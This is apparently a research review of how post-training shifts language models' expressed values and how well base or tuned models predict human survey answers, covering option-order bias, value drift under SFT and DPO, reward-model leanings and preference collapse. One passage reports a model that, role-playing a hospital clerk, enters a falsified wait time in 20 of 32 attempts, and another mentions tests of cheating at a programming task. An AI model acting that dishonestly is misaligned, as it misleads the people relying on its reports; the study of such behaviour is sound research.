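The averaging may have exaggerated this evenness, especially for the small models, because it can dilute a faint preference in a model with a strong letter bias, as the invented 0.54 shows. The same pattern also appeared in about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and 2,300 from international surveys of attitudes and values, so it isn't limited to census questions, which have little obvious connection to values and can ask for facts a model has no clear way to know, such as the sex of an unspecified person. The result is best read as a finding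 about older models, because the newest in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3, and recent large base models do beat a uniform baseline on the later benchmark SimBench. The adjustment is still needed, since nobody can tell from an unadjusted reading which kind of model they have.

### Typos and loaded questions

Option order is only one source of noise. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) built 2,578 pairs of original and altered poll questions. Some alterations are known to sway people, such as turning a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree that...?", while others, such as swapping letters inside words, don't change people's answers. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question from nine models and checked whether the answers changed as people's would.

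No model matched people throughout, though the base version of Llama 2 70B came closest. Every model reacted to at least some of the typos. Llama 2 models trained with RLHF reacted less than their base versions to loaded wording but more to typos. In the 29 typo conditions that significantly changed the answers of both versions of a model, the RLHF version shifted more in 23, and its shifts were 81% larger on average. So a designer can't assume that the post-trained version gives the more reliable reading, because it may ignore a leading phrase that would sway many people and still change its answer because of a misspelling.

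This experiment also bears on whether a spread-out answer reflects a weak opinion. People with weak opinions are easier to sway with loaded wording, so if a model's entropy measured weak opinion in the human sense, the model should shift most on questions where its entropy is high. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such relation in seven of the nine models.

It therefore makes sense to average over paraphrases as well as option orders. In Laubrock's experiments, post-training changed how well a model's answers separated human from AI texts by 0.43 on average, in the study's units and ignoring direction. Moving the question from after the text to before it altered that change by 0.30 on average, which suggests that an effect found with only one prompt could easily be due to that prompt.

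### How a know-nothing model wins

The simplest way to compare a model with people is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two options, it is the absolute difference in either option's share, so 60/40 and 50/50 splits are 0.10 apart.

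Consider two crude models. One has learned nothing and answers 50/50 to everything. The other always identifies the more popular answer but gives it 95%, as an overconfident post-trained model might. Their distances from people depend on how divided people are:

| People's answers | 50/50 model | 95/5 model |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 92/8 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The know-nothing model scores much better on the divisive question, although only the other model's output could have shown what most people think. On the lopsided question, the other model scores better. The two tie when the majority is 72.5%, halfway between 50% and 95%.

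Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the mix of questions. If a survey contained only these two kinds of question, the 50/50 model would have the lower average distance whenever more than about 61% of the questions were divisive. Opinion surveys tend to favour divisive questions, since polling a consensus reveals little. They can therefore give too good a score to a model that spreads its answers evenly for no good reason. Other common measures, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, rank the models in the same order as this distance does in each row of the table.

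### What happened to OpinionQA's claims

The same arithmetic can make a model appear to favor one group's views over another's. Suppose one group splits 55/45 on a question and another splits 85/15. A model that answers 50/50 is 0.05 from the first group and 0.35 from the second. If the first group is more evenly divided on many questions, a model that answers 50/50 on all of them will seem to share that group's opinions, although it has none.

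In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, a set of American poll questions with the answers of about 60 demographic groups, to find out whose opinions language models reflect. They concluded that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that models poorly reflected people over 65 and widowed people. Differences in who writes on the internet could explain these results.

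Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for why models appear closer to some groups than others. On the same polls, people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the answers closest to uniform within income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and the widowed give the answers furthest from uniform within age and marital status. Across all the surveys they examined, models appeared more "aligned" with groups whose answers were more evenly spread, whatever the models' training data. The ranking of groups therefore reflects differences between the groups more than it reflects the models.

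OpinionQA also found that RLHF could shift a model toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this could be an artifact of label and order effects, but their case for this is less complete. Before adjustment, three of the larger tuned models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) departed from the simple relation between alignment and entropy. A model could also have both evenly spread answers and a real political lean. The criticism does establish that an unadjusted alignment score can't demonstrate such a lean.

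### A second look at the base models' advantage

Sorensen and colleagues' finding that base models are closer than tuned ones to human survey answers needs the same scrutiny. They used 741 questions that both Americans and Japanese people had answered, and they didn't average over different orders of the answer options. In their appendix, the average entropy of Americans' answers was 0.99 (not divided by log n), while base models ranged from 1.19 to 1.40 and all but one of the tuned models from 0.51 to 0.81. Base models therefore spread their answers too evenly, and most tuned models concentrated them too much. On divisive questions, this would give base models an advantage even if their answers contained no information about people's views.

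A control in the appendix helps to measure that advantage. The researchers randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the options and compared the result with people's answers again. Shuffling keeps the entropy exactly as it was but destroys any information about which option is popular. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances from Americans' answers, where lower is closer:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base, shuffled | Tuned, shuffled |
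|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 family | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The base version of Gemma is 0.16 closer to Americans than the tuned version, both before and after shuffling. The gap is also unchanged for Llama 2 13B, and it grows in the other two rows. Shuffling removes all of the models' information about which answers are popular, so spread alone could account for the base models' advantage.

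Every model matched people less well when its probabilities were shuffled among the answers, so the probabilities weren't pure noise. Sorensen and colleagues cautiously took this as a sign of some real similarity to people. The tuned models lost at least as much as the base models, which suggests that tuning mainly made them overconfident and didn't remove their information about which answers are popular. This inference has two weaknesses. Shuffling can hurt a concentrated distribution more than an even one. And if surveys tend to list popular answers first, a model that merely prefers "A" would also match people better before shuffling than after. Averaging over answer orders before shuffling would settle whether a preference for "A" explains the drop.

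The comparison is therefore evidence that tuned models are overconfident, which a designer might correct by spreading out their answers, but it isn't good evidence that base models contain more information about what people value.

### Two tests for a prior

A useful reading should beat the know-nothing model, so the first thing to check is whether

TV(model, people) < TV(uniform, people)

The questions have to include lopsided ones, because no model can beat a uniform answer where people really do split evenly.

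This condition differs from the comparison that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report for GPT-4, the model closest to the census in their study. GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. But an answer can be closer to uniform than to people and still beat a uniform guess. If people split 92/8 and a model answers 65/35, the model is 0.15 from uniform and 0.27 from people, while a uniform guess would be 0.42 from people. The GPT-4 figure therefore shows that its answers were too even or wrong on most questions, but not how often they were worse than a uniform guess.

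A model should beat the baseline, and its entropy should also vary across questions as people's does. The 95/5 model beats the baseline on any survey with enough lopsided questions, but a prior that is always 95% sure would still mislead an assistant about Mara, because people are divided on choices like hers. People's normalized entropy falls from 0.97 on the 60/40 question to 0.40 on the 92/8 question, while the 50/50 model stays at 1 and the 95/5 model at 0.29, so both models fail this test. A researcher can apply the test to a whole survey by correlating the model's entropy with people's across questions.

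The entropy test doesn't measure which answer most people favor, since an 8/92 split has the same entropy as a 92/8 split. A model that correctly predicted how divided people are on each question but always reversed the majority would pass it perfectly. That model would fail the baseline test, with a distance of 0.84 in this example against the baseline's 0.42, so a designer needs both tests.

A designer who wants an estimate for Mara herself also needs the model to capture how people's values are related. Suppose 60% of people put their parents first and half of all people are religious, but the share who put their parents first is 80% among the religious and 40% among everyone else. A model could get both overall figures right and still treat them as unrelated. Given that Mara is religious, it would still estimate a 60% chance that she puts her parents first, when the correct figure is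 80%. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for this kind of failure by checking whether a model's answers to different questions rise and fall together across groups as people's do.

They tried it on 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One method told a general-purpose model to answer as a member of the group. The other used versions of a model fine-tuned on what members of each group had written on Reddit. Fine-tuning matched people's answers to individual questions more closely. Prompting reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better, but neither method came close to the human pattern. The correlations are between group averages, so they don't directly show whether a model can predict one of a person's answers from another.

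Models can do better on that narrower task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 predicted a voter's answer to one election-survey question fairly well from the voter's answers to the others. But when the same researchers had models fill in whole questionnaires from scratch, a simple classifier could tell the results from real census records more than 90% of the time. So a model may be somewhat useful once an assistant knows a good deal about Mara, even if it is a poor source of assumptions about a stranger.

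### Structure that the answers hide

One objection is that these tests measure only a model's outputs. A base model that chooses by letter may hold information that never reaches its answers, just as a student who fills in the wrong boxes on an answer sheet may still know the subject. Two studies of the models' internals support this possibility.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues start from a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave models about 200 short scenarios for each concern and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To find a direction for care in the space of activations, for example, they took the average activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios.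 They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further along that direction than other posts did.

The directions separated posts about each of the five concerns from other posts in all seven base models, so these distinctions arise in pretraining. The separation was modest in places. The paper's minimum standard is equivalent to a post about the concern outscoring another post 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The directions also affect behaviour. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction to the activations raised the model's score for that concern on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The effect of post-training on the separation varied by model family. For example, it made posts about care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and made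 all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B.

Laubrock studied whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns it into an answer, using judgements with known answers, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well in every model. The models' own answers were often near or even below chance, and post-training made them worse on average. But post-training improved answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could tell which of these statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this information until after post-training.

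A base model's uninformative answers may therefore understate what it has learned, and a post-trained model's answers may reflect that learning more or less faithfully than the base model's do. But neither study measures how common any value is among people. The directions that Yu and colleagues found separate posts about care from posts about loyalty, but they don't show which of the two people value more. Steering can raise or lower the model's questionnaire score, but nothing inside the model shows which setting matches a population. Laubrock's judgements concern facts about particular texts and statements, not the share of people who hold a view.

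A researcher could train a probe to predict population shares directly. This would still require human data, because the researcher would need survey results for many training questions and for others held back for testing. The probe might also learn a pattern that holds only for the questions it was trained on. In Laubrock's study, classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, and a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to swap the categories when applied to chat messages.

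Laubrock also tested how much a stated base rate changes a model's estimates. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts came from an AI and others that 80% did. That change multiplies the prior odds by 16, so under Bayes' rule the odds that a given text came from an AI should also rise by a factor of 16. The odds rose by less than this in base models and by more in most post-trained models. If values work the same way, telling a post-trained model that 80% of people put their parents first would move its estimate for Mara further than the figure justifies. Entering a known survey figure directly into Bayes' rule is safer than writing it into the prompt.

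## Finding what post-training changed in a model's values

Suppose careful measurements put the probability of "parents" at 0.60 in the base model and 0.90 in its post-trained version. A designer choosing between them would want to know what caused the difference. The shift might deserve some weight in a prior about Mara if it came from raters' considered judgements, but it deserves much less if it came from example answers written by an older chatbot.

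Researchers can track what post-training changed by putting the same value questions to every saved checkpoint, from the base model to the finished assistant. If the probability of a given answer is 0.60 in the base model, 0.85 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.90 after preference tuning, then supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.25 and preference tuning by 0.05. This shows when the change happened but not why, because each stage has its own data, training algorithm and prompt format. To separate the effects of these factors, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

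Most studies of this kind measure expressed values, the positions a model takes in its own answers. A model that always defends immigration might still correctly estimate how many people oppose it. The findings therefore apply more directly when a designer treats the model as a survey respondent, as in the reading procedure for Mara, than when the designer asks it what share of a population holds a view.

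### SFT and stances on immigration

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers took 550 questions from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. Each checkpoint generated five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

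Two numbers describe each change. *Drift magnitude* is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

For SFT, the researchers used two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between users and GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks and answers). On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15.

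The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them a view on immigration. Any post-trained prior may therefore reflect the tendencies of whichever model wrote the example answers, such as GPT-3.5's cautious answers, which are not evidence about what people value.

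*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar finding in much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the production models on tests of moral dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at a programming task. The team limits the claim to Gemini, and the tests cover safety behaviour, which is a small part of what people mean by values.

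A trait can be hard to remove even when it is known to come from SFT. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, by the same team, reports that deleting the examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

### When preference tuning changes values

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two standard sets of preference comparisons, using three algorithms. PPO, the traditional algorithm for RLHF, penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. DPO also measures changes relative to the SFT model. SimPO drops that reference and trains the model until the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. With one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer changed as follows:

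| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from preference tuning minimal, which seems too strong. SimPO raised support for immigration by more than SFT on Alpaca did. DPO's small figures also don't show that it moved stances on immigration the other way, raising opposition by 0.10 while neutrality fell by 0.12. A safer claim is that preference tuning usually moved stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

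They attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which mostly take the same stance and differ in style, such as length or tone. Such pairs provide little training signal for changing a model's values. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, so that they could label either answer as the preferred one.

With this stronger signal, the results depended heavily on the algorithm. On immigration, when the supportive answers were preferred, the reported drift towards support was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the 3-billion-parameter Llama only partway, without making opposition its main stance. PPO again changed almost nothing, although weakening its penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger shifts.

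This makes it hard to infer the raters' preferences from a tuned model. Three developers could start from the same SFT model, use the same comparisons and end up with three different priors about Mara. A designer who gets 0.9 from one of these models can't tell how strongly the raters favoured "parents" without knowing how the developer trained it.

### Value rankings and the habit of refusing

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose preference data did change its values. The Allen Institute for AI, which made the model, publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The researchers tested the base model and then the checkpoints after SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

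The test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. For each query, Claude wrote example answers that favour or oppose each value to different degrees, on a scale from 0 to 6. A language model judge uses these examples to score Olmo's answer for both values, and the value with the higher score wins the match.

A Bradley-Terry model, similar to a rating system for chess players, turns the results into a ranking. It gives each value i a score sᵢ, chosen so that the following formula fits the matches as well as possible:

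P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A value that scores one point above another should win about 73% of their matches. This percentage comes from the formula that reward models use for raters' choices, with values in place of answers. The accuracy of the rankings depends on the model. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, the source of the ranking method, reports that they correctly predicted 88.1% of new matches for xAI's Grok-4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing would get 50%, and a low figure suggests that the model has no stable order of values on these questions.

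Olmo's ranking of values changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO. It changed less during SFT on reasoning and least during the final reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT and fell again during DPO. These results are consistent with Bhatia and colleagues, who had already used synthetic data to show that preference tuning can change values when the compared answers differ in values. The sizes of the changes in the two studies aren't comparable, though, because a ranking records only the order of values and can change a lot when the answers change slightly.

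Much of the change in Olmo's value ranking may reflect how often it refuses requests. For some values, the example answers that most strongly favour the value are refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining to help copy something. Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated example answers that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. The researchers conclude that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less often.

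If a post-trained model declines to guess why Mara turned down the job, training probably taught it to avoid speculating about named people. But a judge could record the refusal as a strong commitment to privacy, and a designer might then conclude that training had taught the model to value privacy over family. The researchers tried to prevent such misreadings by rewriting the queries so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer refused them. Changes in values still correlated with the refusal scores, though less strongly, so refusal is probably one sign of a more general caution.

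Sun and colleagues could partly predict the effect of DPO without running it. They measured how the model's activations differed between preferred and rejected answers, and compared that difference with a direction for each value. The predicted order of changes correlated with the actual order at 0.741, but they suspect the method mostly detected the change in refusals.

Contrary to prediction, training Olmo on a dataset of comparisons meant to teach harmlessness made it less safe. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but still much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself, so learning to imitate them made it worse. To predict which way training will move a model's values, we need to know the model's starting point as well as the raters' choices.

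### Judging, acting and the format problem

The studies so far examine models' answers to questions. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's judgments about what is right with its choices when it plays the person deciding. In one of the 248 main scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but an average below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked about Dana in the third person, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct consistently answered that she should enter the true figure. When told "You are Dana" and asked to choose, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

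Every scenario has a control version without the temptation, which shows how much of the gap between the model's judgement and its choices comes from the change of role alone. Among scenarios selected because Olmo's choices showed some effect of the pressure, the model acted against its judgement in 19%, compared with 10% of the control versions. One of the paper's confidence intervals for this difference reaches zero, but a finer measurement based on option probabilities gives stronger evidence of a small effect.

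The same model can answer "What should Mara do?" and "You are Mara. What do you do?" differently, which matters when its answers serve as a prior about her values. The first wording is better suited to estimating what Mara would value on reflection, and the second is closer to asking what actually motivates her. A designer who changes the wording between checkpoints could mistake the effect of giving the model a role for an effect of training.

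Reblitz-Richardson also found that the usual comparison between a base model and its post-trained version can get the direction of a change wrong. A base model has no chat format, so the two versions can only be given the same prompt in plain text. The paper measured the probability of the dishonest or otherwise wrong option when the model acts, minus its probability when the model judges, with no temptation present. In plain text, this difference fell from +0.024 for Olmo's base model to −0.019 after SFT, which would suggest that SFT made the model more cautious when it acted. But in the chat format that SFT had trained it to use, the same checkpoint scored +0.033.

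No standard correction is available, because the sign reversed in both Allen Institute training recipes the study tested but not in Meta's. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the base model's figures as descriptive and relies on comparisons between later checkpoints, each in its own chat format. In these comparisons, DPO increased the model's general lean towards the advantageous option from 0.021 to 0.033, but not the extra effect of temptation.

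The warning also applies to the other studies. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to the base models' prompts so they would answer. Some of the rapid change early in SFT may come from the model learning what an answer looks like. The difference between WildChat and Alpaca is more reliable evidence, because both runs started from the same base model and any error in measuring that model affects them equally.

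Comparing two finished models built on the same base model also avoids the problem. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 share the same pretrained weights. On 586 scenarios, including twins and variants, temptation widened the gap between acting and judging by 0.028 in Meta's model and by 0.001 in Tulu 3, indistinguishable from zero. Tulu 3 already showed no effect after SFT, so the difference arose early. Both effects are small compared with the shift of about 0.6 in each model when it was explicitly instructed to choose the wrong option. Still, the comparison shows that the post-training recipe can determine whether this effect appears.

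### What reward models inherit

The opposite experiment keeps the recipe fixed and changes the base model. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models. They first examined ten leading reward models based on Gemma or Llama, asking them 54 versions of questions about the best and worst things in the world. They then ranked the models' scores for words related to agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or to communion, such as "love" and "family".

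Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't simply scoring certain words higher regardless of the question. The difference is only relative, since even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words (3.67 and 2.33 on average), compared with 5 and none for Gemma-based models.

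The ten models differed in more than their base, so the researchers also trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, it took about 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

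Even that figure isn't a general threshold. Reward models based on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those based on Gemma, and they still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leaning in values.

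Meta and Google had already instruction-tuned the starting models in these experiments, so that tuning could have contributed to the gap. But the untuned versions of Gemma and Llama differ in the same way, as described earlier, so the gap probably began in pretraining.

A base model's lean can enter a post-trained prior twice, through the base probabilities in the tuning formula and through the reward model. Suppose one base model gives odds of 1.5 for "parents" over "ease" and another gives odds of 1 (probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 for "parents"). If a single reward model multiplied both odds by six, the probabilities would become 0.90 and 0.86, removing most of the difference. But if each developer built a reward model on its own base, the first might still multiply the odds by six and the second by only four. The probabilities would then be 0.90 and 0.80, as far apart as before tuning,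 even though the raters were the same.

Post-training also seems to build its assistant from characters already in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction in the activations of post-trained Gemma and Llama models that corresponds to assistant-like behavior. Shifting the base models' activations along this direction made them write more like helpful human characters and mention religious or spiritual purposes much less often. If post-training shifts models the same way, the assistant may under-represent religious motives, which would be a serious fault in a prior for a population where religion matters to many people.

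A base model and its post-trained version are not independent sources of evidence. If both favour "parents", the reason may simply be a shared slant from the pretraining text. Agreement between models from different families is somewhat better evidence, though their training texts surely overlap.

### How clean are base checkpoints?

Post-trained models can also influence base models, because base models are now trained on some text written by assistants. Many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data to improve skills such as mathematics, while the learning rate gradually falls. Developers usually release the resulting model as the base model. For OLMo 2, the mixture includes about 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions.

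Its successor's mid-training data was more varied. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5.0% of the 100 billion tokens came from FLAN and 1.1% from the SFT data for Tulu 3. At least another 3.4% was reasoning written by other models (QwQ, Gemini and Llama Nemotron). So the "base" model had already been trained on answers that the same institute had used to post-train a different assistant.

Assuming the Olmo value study started from the released base checkpoint, some of the influence of instruction data was already present before SFT, so the change measured during SFT would understate that influence. The presence of instruction data in base training also weakens the claim that no group of raters or developers has filtered a base model's account of human motives.

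Other developers disclose less. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such data. Developers can also use mid-training to instil values on purpose. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, then on conversations that displayed those traits. They credit the conversations with making the traits robust, so training on the documents alone may have less effect.

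Training on such text may not change a model's values. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested how models report on themselves, using 32 checkpoints from the base training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose training text included conversations with assistants. The measured behaviour stayed flat over four trillion tokens. That is some reassurance, but it concerns one behaviour in one small model, and such text may affect self-reports differently from judgements about people like Mara.

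The obvious alternative is an older base model. The same study used Pythia for comparison because its training text dates from before assistant conversations were common. But the Pythia models it used had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Small, old base models tend to spread their answers to survey questions almost evenly across the options once researchers average over option orders, so they provide little information about human values even if they are free of chatbot influence.

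For most purposes, a recent model with a checkpoint from before mid-training is a better choice. *Graft organisms*, a set of experimental models built on Olmo 3, relies on such a checkpoint, which Olmo 3's developers published. Asking the checkpoints from before and after mid-training the questions about Mara, in the same plain-text format, would show whether that stage changed the answers. This comparison wouldn't show the effect of chatbot text already on the web when the developers collected their main pretraining data, because both checkpoints would have been trained on it.

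## Measuring how far post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training can change which value a model favours and shrink the range of values it expresses. For a prior, the narrowing can do more harm than the change in which value is favoured. A little evidence about Mara will correct a prior that wrongly favours one of her motives by 60 to 40, but a prior that favours the wrong motive by 99 to 1 needs far more. If a model ignores evidence in its prompt, adding evidence there can't correct it.

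### From a modest preference to near-certainty

Preference tuning penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, usually the SFT model, because reward models make mistakes that a model pursuing only a high score would learn to exploit. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

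Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for it, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds that constraint with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

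r(y) − (1/β)(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + β r(y) plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula for tuned models used earlier:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Some papers, including this one, put β in front of the penalty instead. The reward is then divided by β, so a small β means strong tuning. A β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 in this report.

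With two answers, the formula reduces to

tuned odds = starting odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose the starting model gives "parents first" a probability of 0.55, and the reward for that answer is 0.5 higher than the reward for "ease first".

| β | exp(β × 0.5) | Odds of "parents first" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
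| 10 | 148 | 181 | 0.99 |

Training settles on 0.90 when β is 4 because that probability gives the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. With the reward for "ease first" set to zero, a probability of 0.90 gives an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.073, for a total of 0.377. Staying at 0.55 gives 0.275 with no penalty, and going to 0.99 gives 0.495 with a penalty of 0.136, for a total of 0.359.

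A reward gap of 0.5 doesn't require strong agreement among raters. Under the usual model of raters' choices, described by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, it means that about 62% of raters prefer the "parents" answer. If the reward model captures their preferences exactly, the reward gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so

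tuned odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^β

At β = 1, a starting model that was evenly split would reproduce the raters' split. At β = 10, the raters' odds of 1.65 are raised to the tenth power, which is 148. If only 51% of raters preferred "parents", the probability of the model giving that answer would be 0.65 at β = 10, and it would take a β of about 110 to reach 0.99. With no penalty, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the best policy is to give the majority's answer every time, even when the majority is 51%.

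Xiao and colleagues call the extreme outcome *preference collapse*, in which the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They emphasize that a lopsided starting model can also cause it. If raters split 50/50 between two answers but the starting model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, even a perfectly accurate reward model scores both answers equally, so the probability stays at 0.99 after tuning.

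Such lopsided starting points seem to be common when the answers are whole passages. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, and the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the passage grows. The difference in probability between two written accounts of Mara may therefore depend on their lengths as much as on her likely motives.

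Real training can also narrow answers more than the formula predicts. The formula leaves the proportions between equally rewarded answers unchanged. If raters only marked accounts of Mara as plausible or implausible, the ideal tuned model would keep the starting model's proportions among the plausible ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to match those proportions, but can learn to give the same plausible account every time and earn nearly the full reward. When the penalty is weak, training then tends toward that single account. This prediction is qualitative, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much extra narrowing to expect.

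### Why losing steerability is worse than a narrow default

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes *default collapse*, the concentration of a model's ordinary answers on one perspective, from loss of *steerability*, the ability to take up a perspective that the prompt specifies. Either can occur without the other, so a model with default collapse may still be able to express other perspectives when asked.

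Which problem matters depends on how an assistant uses the model. If the assistant asks for a starting probability and applies Bayes' rule itself, default collapse is the main concern. The assistant could instead put what it knows about Mara into the prompt and ask for an updated estimate. This is often more practical because nobody has to work out a likelihood for every detail of her life, but it depends on the model adjusting its estimate to those details.

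Suppose the prompt adds that Mara once turned down a job next door to her parents because it would have meant moving house. Suppose also that she is 20 times as likely to have done this if she puts her ease first as if she puts her parents first. A model that started with a probability of 0.55 for "parents first" and updated correctly would lower the odds from 1.2 to 0.06, which is a probability of about 0.06. After tuning at β = 10, the same model's odds would fall from 181 to 9, which is still a probability of 0.90, assuming that raters favour the "parents" answer just as much when they know about the other job.

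That answer is badly wrong, but the evidence still changed the odds by the right factor. A designer who knew that tuning had multiplied the odds by 148 could divide by 148 and recover 0.06. If the evidence no longer moved the odds at all, this correction couldn't restore its effect. Correcting the default would improve the guess about strangers, but the designer would get that same guess for Mara, whatever she had done.

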